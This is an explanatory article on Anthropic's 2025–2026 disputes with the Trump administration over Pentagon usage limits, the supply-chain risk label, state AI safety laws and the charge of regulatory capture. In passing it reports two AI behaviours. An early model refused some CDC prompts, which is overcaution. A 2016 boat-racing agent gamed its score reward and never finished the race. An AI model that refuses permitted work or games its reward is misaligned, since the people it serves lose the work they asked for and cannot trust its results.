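# The Trump administration's clashes with Anthropic over safety advocacy and usage limits, 2025–2026

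## Anthropic, the Trump administration and what they disagree about

Anthropic is a California company that makes Claude, a large language model. Such a model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write and, if given access to software tools, carry out tasks with little or no supervision. The company has been in dispute with President Donald Trump's administration since 2025. They first disagreed over state AI laws and Anthropic's public warnings about AI. By early 2026 the main dispute was with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). Pentagon leaders wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every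 federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and his defense secretary announced that the company was a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on two versions of that finding, while other parts of the government have continued to work with the company.

### What Anthropic is and what it asks for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly advocates AI safety, and the company publishes research on how language models affect society. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described the company's technical concern that a model's output can depart from its trainers' intentions or reproduce skewed judgments from its training data. The danger grows when the model acts on its own in the world. The commercial version of Claude therefore has three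 layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which is called alignment. It runs safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy, a set of contract terms that restrict what customers may do with Claude. The Pentagon dispute is about this policy, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing on military systems, so it has to rely on the customer's promise to comply.

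For Amodei and Anthropic, safety also covers what governments, including their own, should not do with AI. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons, among other subjects, and called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI inside democracies. A government that is also a customer might take this badly.

The company's requests to lawmakers are more ordinary. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading developers. Anthropic also repeatedly opposed a bill, proposed by the administration, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and Amodei has urged tighter controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. In September 2026 Amodei went further and published an essay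 asking AI companies to slow down, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Bloomberg report. He wanted the government to exempt Anthropic and its competitors from antitrust law for the safety talks that a coordinated slowdown would need, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may otherwise be breaking the law. Sam Altman, who runs the rival lab OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported the idea.

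Amodei's public remarks about the administration have been mixed. He once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". In October 2025, under attack from the White House, he published a statement strongly agreeing with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximize AI's helpful applications and minimize its harmful ones.

### The officials

Trump himself took part mostly through social media posts, and his post of 27 February 2026 became an order to the whole federal government.

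David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the administration's chief voice on AI policy for over a year. Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) covered his appointment in December 2024. His formal title was Special Advisor on AI and Crypto, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). He was a special government employee, a status that let him keep working in the private sector but capped his service at 130 days a year. Because the cap counts only days worked, he could still hold the post fifteen months later. Nandita Bose (2026) reported for Reuters on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down and would become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts. He told Bloomberg that he would continue to help advance the AI policy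 framework that Trump had released the week before, and he was still responding to Amodei in interviews that September.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided on the Pentagon's penalties. The main one is the supply-chain risk label, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive technology purchases. Congress created one version in 2010 because it feared an adversary might sabotage or subvert the military's information systems. Axios, in *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), noted that the government usually reserves this penalty for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei.

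Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, ran the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and the other AI firms. He later set out the government's reasons for the label in a four-page memorandum.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, departed from the Pentagon's line on Anthropic. In early September 2026, a day after Lutnick made conflicting comments about the company, Michael wrote on X that it remained a supply-chain risk for the department and the defense industry (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, 2026). Curi described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

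### What the administration wants from AI

The administration's argument begins with China. At a conference in San Francisco in October 2025, Sacks said that the United States was in an AI race and that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to win it. On this view, delay is dangerous, and rules that cause it need a very good justification. Trump expressed the same thought on 27 September 2026, hours before he had dinner with Amodei, when he said of AI that he was for "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*).

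Sacks opposes state laws because he thinks a "patchwork" of as many as fifty sets of requirements would slow American companies down and might lose the country its lead in the race. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, also objected on democratic grounds, accusing safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". One state's law could have that effect because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for that state. The administration wants preemption, meaning federal law that overrides or bars state law on the same subject, so that companies face one national standard.

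Sacks wanted few rules for AI, but he accepted some. In the interview that 凤凰网 relayed, he agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that large AI companies should answer for unsafe products under liability law. He called making a safe product a basic obligation of the company and objected to labs that, as he saw it, were using safety to bargain for an antitrust exemption. He said labs could slow down without the government if they thought they needed to. He was also willing to accept some national transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. This position is closer to what Anthropic supported in SB 53 than either side's tone would suggest. However, Sacks had left the czar's post by then, and Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI on social media the same day.

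Anthropic and the administration both see China as a threat but disagree about chip exports. Amodei wants tighter controls because he regards Chinese access to advanced chips as a threat to national security. Sacks talks about the Chinese threat at least as often, but Bose reported that he oversaw a loosening of the Biden-era restrictions on chip shipments to China.

Finally, the administration wants to get AI into military use quickly and without conditions from the seller. Hegseth set out this aim in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the developer's policy prohibits it.

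### Business before the break

Until late 2025 Anthropic was, by most measures, a favoured supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed this history in detail and treated nearly all of it as undisputed.

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defense contractors built Claude into their own products. The terms for this work were looser than the commercial ones, and by January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

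The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, authorized Claude at the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. A month later the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

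The government's lawyers later emphasized a 2025 episode in which Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. Anthropic said that, apart from the later talks over usage limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The company had an interest in saying so, but defense officials also spoke well of Claude to Axios on the day of the break. Claude was then the only AI model in use on the military's classified systems. The military had used it in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, and one official admitted that removing it would be a "huge pain in the ass".

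Officials cleared Anthropic while both limits were in its terms. According to the court, the Pentagon identified no potential supply-chain risk in the company before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth had announced the label. This history is awkward for the government but does not settle the matter, because a customer can come to distrust a supplier during a bad negotiation. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level rose as the contract talks went on.

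### Two quarrels

Anthropic and the Trump administration had two separate disputes, each involving different government officials.

The quarrel over regulation is about what Anthropic says. In October 2025, Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve oneself, for instance by supporting rules that a large company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals cannot. Sacks denied targeting the company. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use, and said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Both sides were arguing, in public posts and statements, about rules that would bind every large developer.

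The dispute over use is about what Anthropic lets its customers do with Claude. In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions first. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weaponry." Pentagon officials told Axios that those terms leave many gray areas and that the military cannot litigate individual cases with a private company. They said the military has its own standards and procedures for deciding how to use a tool once it has bought it. Amodei replied that he did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

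The two disputes are separate, and a company could take a side in one without taking a side in the other. It could, for example, lobby for state AI bills and still sell to the military without conditions. An official who thinks Anthropic is wrong about SB 53 can argue with it, while one who dislikes its contract terms can buy from another supplier. Nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to switch. The US District Court for the Northern District of California affirmed that right in the same order in which it ruled for Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The lawsuits concern penalties that went well beyond a change of supplier.

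On 27 February 2026, Hegseth and Trump criticised Anthropic in the contract dispute using language similar to that of the earlier dispute over AI regulation. In October 2025, Krishnan had complained about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He grouped it with the AI safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left. In February, when Hegseth announced a decision about Anthropic as a military supplier, he attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company. The similar wording does not prove that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's views on regulation, but it makes it harder to believe that the dispute was only about two clauses in a contract.

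### Timeline

- March 2025: The Pentagon begins to use Claude Gov.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Amodei publishes a rebuttal.
- 4 December 2025: Amodei and Michael begin three months of emails about the two limits.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
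- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the clause.
- 27 February 2026: Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk label.
- Late March 2026: A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocks the government's measures, as AP (2026) reported.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces a program to use Mythos, a new model, for cyber defense; talks with the White House follow.
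- 8 April 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to block the blacklisting, according to AP.
- 27 August 2026: The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 25 September 2026: News of the appeals court's decision for the Pentagon appears in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- 27 September 2026: Trump has dinner with Amodei.
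- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks for a rehearing of the 2–1 decision, a request that Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would likely grant.

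## The fight over state AI laws

Anthropic first quarreled openly with the administration over a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans in Congress added in the first half of 2025 to the budget bill that carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium would have kept states from enforcing many of their existing AI laws, including rules on political and sexually explicit deepfakes, Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. It would also have stopped more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures, according to Tene in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. It included no federal rules to replace the state measures.

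Senate rules let a budget bill pass by simple majority but largely confine it to matters of money. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to federal funds for building internet infrastructure, so states that wanted the money would have to refrain from regulating AI. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, backed the measure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The White House defended it by arguing, as Sacks still does, against a patchwork of state laws.

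Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay that June. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly and objected that Congress would be removing the states' rules without writing any of its own. He proposed instead a federal transparency law that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for serious dangers and what they do about them.

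The moratorium's other opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell argued that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". The tally understated support for the idea, since Cruz himself voted with the majority after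 his deal collapsed.

### California's SB 53

Meanwhile, California's legislature was working on the kind of transparency law that Amodei wanted from Congress. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier (KQED, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

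SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Smaller companies, those below $500 million in annual revenue, are exempt from the heavier duties. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies above that revenue threshold.

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) listed what SB 53 requires of such a company. It must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to a mass-casualty event. Before releasing a powerful new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and of the steps it took to follow the framework. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report violations or serious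 dangers, and it allows fines for companies that break their published commitments. SB 53 thus leaves each company to write its own technical standard, which the state then enforces.

Legislators softened the bill before it passed. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they cause actual harm. Companies send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but the public does not see them. The amendments also barred local governments from regulating frontier models, much as Sacks wanted Washington to bar states from regulating AI.

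Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly for practical reasons. It would have preferred a federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations" (Sacks also used the word "patchwork"), but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that SB 53 mostly wrote into law what leading labs already did. Competition might otherwise tempt labs to cut back on safety work and disclosure, it said, but under the law no lab would lose ground by continuing them. Because SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, the endorsement invited the suspicion of self-interest that Sacks voiced a month later.

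### Trump's order against state laws

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress passed no statute, and on 11 December Trump issued an executive order instead. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), repeats the patchwork argument and adds that the burden is worst for start-ups. Trump also accused some states of forcing ideological bias into AI models and of regulating beyond their own borders. The only law he cited was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might make a model give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

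The order works indirectly, through lawsuits and money, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can override a state law, and a court can strike one down.

Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law interferes with trade between the states, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate, or that existing federal regulations override it. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, partly to identify laws for the task force to challenge.

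States on the commerce secretary's list would lose their share of whatever remains in a $42.45 billion federal broadband program after the networks are paid for. Agencies were also to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state that had already passed an offending law could get a grant by signing a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

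Trump also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. He directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The order does not mention SB 53, but a national disclosure standard would bear directly on it, as would a separate instruction to look for state laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

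Four days after the signing, Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to expect little practical effect in the short and medium term. That forecast has held up fairly well. The attorney general announced the task force on time, in the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), but the administration acted more slowly on the funding threat. Guidance on $21 billion of broadband money, including which states might be ineligible, was due on 11 March 2026, but Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported a delay. In June the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026) published a letter to Lutnick complaining that states still lacked basic guidance on the money.

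The clearest test was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law on 9 April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), Proskauer believed this was the government's first attempt to void a state AI law since the order. No court had ruled when Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have helped bring about the change, but Colorado politicians were already trying to amend and delay the law before the Justice Department joined the case.

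Anthropic did not change its position after the order. Eight days later, on 19 December, it became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It also gained a second state law to support that day.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) that Friday. She had first proposed replacing the whole bill with California's wording. Legislators had then bargained some stronger provisions back in, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). For example, New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Otherwise the two laws are closely aligned, as Levi, Cruz Melendez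 and colleagues noted in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check that they are complying. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also let employees report safety concerns anonymously and send monthly updates to anyone who does. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation.

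The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate by 52 votes to 5, WAND reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for it, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* listed Anthropic among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audits and the protection of proprietary information. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

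These three laws are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described them as, in effect, a national framework for AI safety and transparency. OpenAI gave a similar reason for supporting the Illinois bill.

### Congress in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own outline for what it called a "minimally burdensome national standard". Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) stressed that the outline changed no law by itself.

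The first serious bipartisan text came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal safety duties with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because the override was so sweeping. He also wrote that the White House had changed markedly, having paid little attention to AI's security risks until April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability.

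Anthropic published its own proposal on 10 June, with much tougher terms than the previous year's transparency law. Under the framework (Anthropic, 2026), large developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up any of the other three. They would also have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue, unless they spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic also argued that there should be some way to block a dangerous model, but left open whether an agency should do this directly or have to go to court. Amodei wrote in an accompanying essay that it was time to "go beyond transparency"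 (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in this framework. A federal copy of SB 53 would not meet that standard, since SB 53 requires no outside evaluation. Even if a federal law did meet it, Anthropic wanted the law to override state laws only on the functions it took over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. People could still sue under state law, and complying with the federal rules would not shield a company from liability.

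Obernolte and Trahan followed their draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would receive incident reports and license outside verifiers. The bill defines a critical safety incident much as Anthropic's framework does, and both definitions resemble California's. Its override of state law is narrower than anything in Trump's order. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting, but they could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. In September, Senate negotiators had a more forceful draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the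 government stop unsafe models, and override state laws.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control the House from January. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum standard, and state laws that are more protective would remain in force.

### Money in the midterms

Both sides also spent on the November 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs, which can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate, and to groups that do not have to name their donors. The total combines money from donors who disagreed about regulation, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Altman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

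Leading the Future, the best-known group on the industry side, is backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to campaign against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promote them. That aim seems at odds with OpenAI's support for RAISE and SB 315, although Brockman's money is not the company's.

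Anthropic donated to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei donated $1 million of his own money to a super PAC with similar aims, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). These donations were unlikely to improve relations with an administration that already suspected Anthropic of buying itself favourable rules.

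*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, as did the groups' biggest single bet, in South Carolina. Public First probably overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, since Republicans lost the House that night and many of these candidates might have lost anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) offers better evidence that the issue had become awkward for the industry. It found that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics before the vote in response to a backlash from both parties.

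### One rule or many

The case for a single national rule is strongest where state laws conflict. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may also define AI products differently. A large company can hire lawyers to sort this out, but a small one may leave the state. Krishnan also worries that New York's legislature can end up making rules for people in Texas, who have no vote in New York. Two members of Congress called New York a "de facto national regulator" for this reason, S&P Global reported.

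Much of this is fair, but it does not fit the laws that Anthropic supported very well. Those laws exempt small companies from the heavier duties and are largely consistent with one another. Most of the variation is among the 145 AI-related laws that states passed in 2025 on all sorts of subjects. The FRONTIER Act would leave many of those in place, apparently including Schruers's own example, since the bill preserves state protections for children. It would stop the frontier laws from diverging, which is a reasonable concern because Illinois has already added audits and Utah may be next.

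The simplest argument for state laws is that Congress has not acted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. His own bill would require published safety protocols and incident reports. The White House called it unfixable, and he withdrew it earlier in 2026, but he plans to bring it back. Fiefia dislikes even a temporary override of state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the federal draft could leave a period with no working law, because Congress can abolish state laws in a day, while the tests and qualified assessors meant to replace them may take years to develop.

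A supporter of preemption can answer that little would be lost in the meantime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more ambitious state proposals had failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice had passed. If the big labs would publish their safety frameworks anyway, suspending the laws that require it should do little harm. But Anthropic wanted SB 53 because competition might one day make a lab stop publishing, and a voluntary practice offers no protection against that. Fiefia concedes that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a job for the federal government.

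Trahan's floor is meant to satisfy the states' defenders while still giving Congress a role. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, supports a similar approach, in which Congress would find the strongest state protections and match them. A floor would not give Schruers his single rulebook, because companies would still have to follow any state law that went further. Someone would also have to decide which laws go further, which is not always obvious. A state that requires faster incident reports but no audits may be more protective than the federal rule in one respect and less in another.

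## David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made his accusation on 14 October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark. The essay did not mention SB 53 or any other bill.

### Clark's essay

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley and then published in his newsletter, Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, he says, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and so cannot fully explain or predict what they do. His argument does not depend on AI being conscious.

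Clark's "optimism" is his expectation that very powerful AI will arrive soon. He has watched systems improve for a decade as developers gave them more computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle ahead. He fears that more capable systems develop more complicated goals and behave strangely when those goals differ from what people want. He gives an example from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. Researchers there trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The program learned to circle in the middle of the course, repeatedly hitting the same target and setting the boat on fire, and never finished the race. Clark thinks a language model trained to be "helpful" poses the same problem. He also worries that AI has begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

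Clark's requests are fairly modest. He wants people who worry about jobs to force AI companies to share economic data, and people who worry about misaligned systems to force them to publish details. He also expects a crisis, and writes that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take for a plan, as Sacks does. However, Clark wants disclosure rules in place before the crisis comes, and according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he hoped they would spare AI the restrictive, reactive regulation that the nuclear industry got.

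### Sacks's posts and the replies

Besides accusing Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy, Sacks called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). The next day, Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) wrote about the dispute in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks replied that Anthropic had cast itself as a foe, and he blamed its "government affairs and media strategy", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

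Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, and he compared the disclosures Anthropic wanted to the labels on food and medicine. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reported that he also asked whether Sacks had published his own approach to federal regulation. The question was fair in October 2025, since the White House did not send Congress its outline for federal regulation until March 2026.

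The fullest reply came on 21 October from Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He made these points:

- Anthropic worked closely with the government. It had the Pentagon agreement, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had praised Trump's AI Action Plan.
- It hired from both parties, and its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term.
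- It had opposed "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's budget bill, the ten-year moratorium, and would still prefer a federal standard to state laws.
- It had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.
- Tens of thousands of startups were its customers, so it had no reason to hurt them.
- Selling American chips to China was a greater threat to the country's lead than one state law. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sell its services to companies under Chinese control.
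- Its models were not unusually biased. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

The last point answered another of Sacks's complaints, that Anthropic was producing "woke AI". 404 Media covered this in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

Amodei's tone was conciliatory, but as Axios noted, he gave up none of the company's positions. He also understated the disagreement. Anthropic had praised the Action Plan, but it had also called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps". His point about startups is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic profits from startups that build on Claude but competes with those that train their own models or build on someone else's.

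Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and said that some other labs clearly disregarded safety. He disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Nolan reported that Sacks responded by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk, whose lab was not on Hoffman's list, endorsed Sacks. Nobody in this exchange discussed how SB 53 affects small companies.

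Sacks is a venture capitalist too, and investors in startups generally gain when startups face fewer rules. Gizmodo joked that Sacks was worried about regulatory capture as long as it was not his own. His interests are a reason to judge the charge on the evidence, but they do not make him wrong about Anthropic, just as Hoffman's stake does not make him wrong to defend the company.

### How regulatory capture works

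Regulatory capture usually means that a company gains control over the officials who are supposed to police it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping newcomers out. The benefits go to a few firms, which gives them good reason to lobby, while the costs are spread across many customers who hardly notice them.

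A company can also gain from a rule without controlling anyone, if the rule costs its rivals more. Suppose every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on compliance. That would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million, but less than 0.1% for one earning $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025. Sacks means this second kind of capture, and he thinks Anthropic wants to shut out rival startups and open-source models, as Kahn (2026) explained in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

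If Sacks is right, the rules Anthropic supports should burden small companies more than Anthropic, and Anthropic should benefit overall. The word "fear-mongering" also suggests that Anthropic exaggerates dangers it does not believe in, but regulatory capture does not require insincerity. The economist Bruce Yandle wrote about "bootleggers and Baptists": Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the same bans. Anthropic could likewise sincerely fear AI and stand to gain from its regulation.

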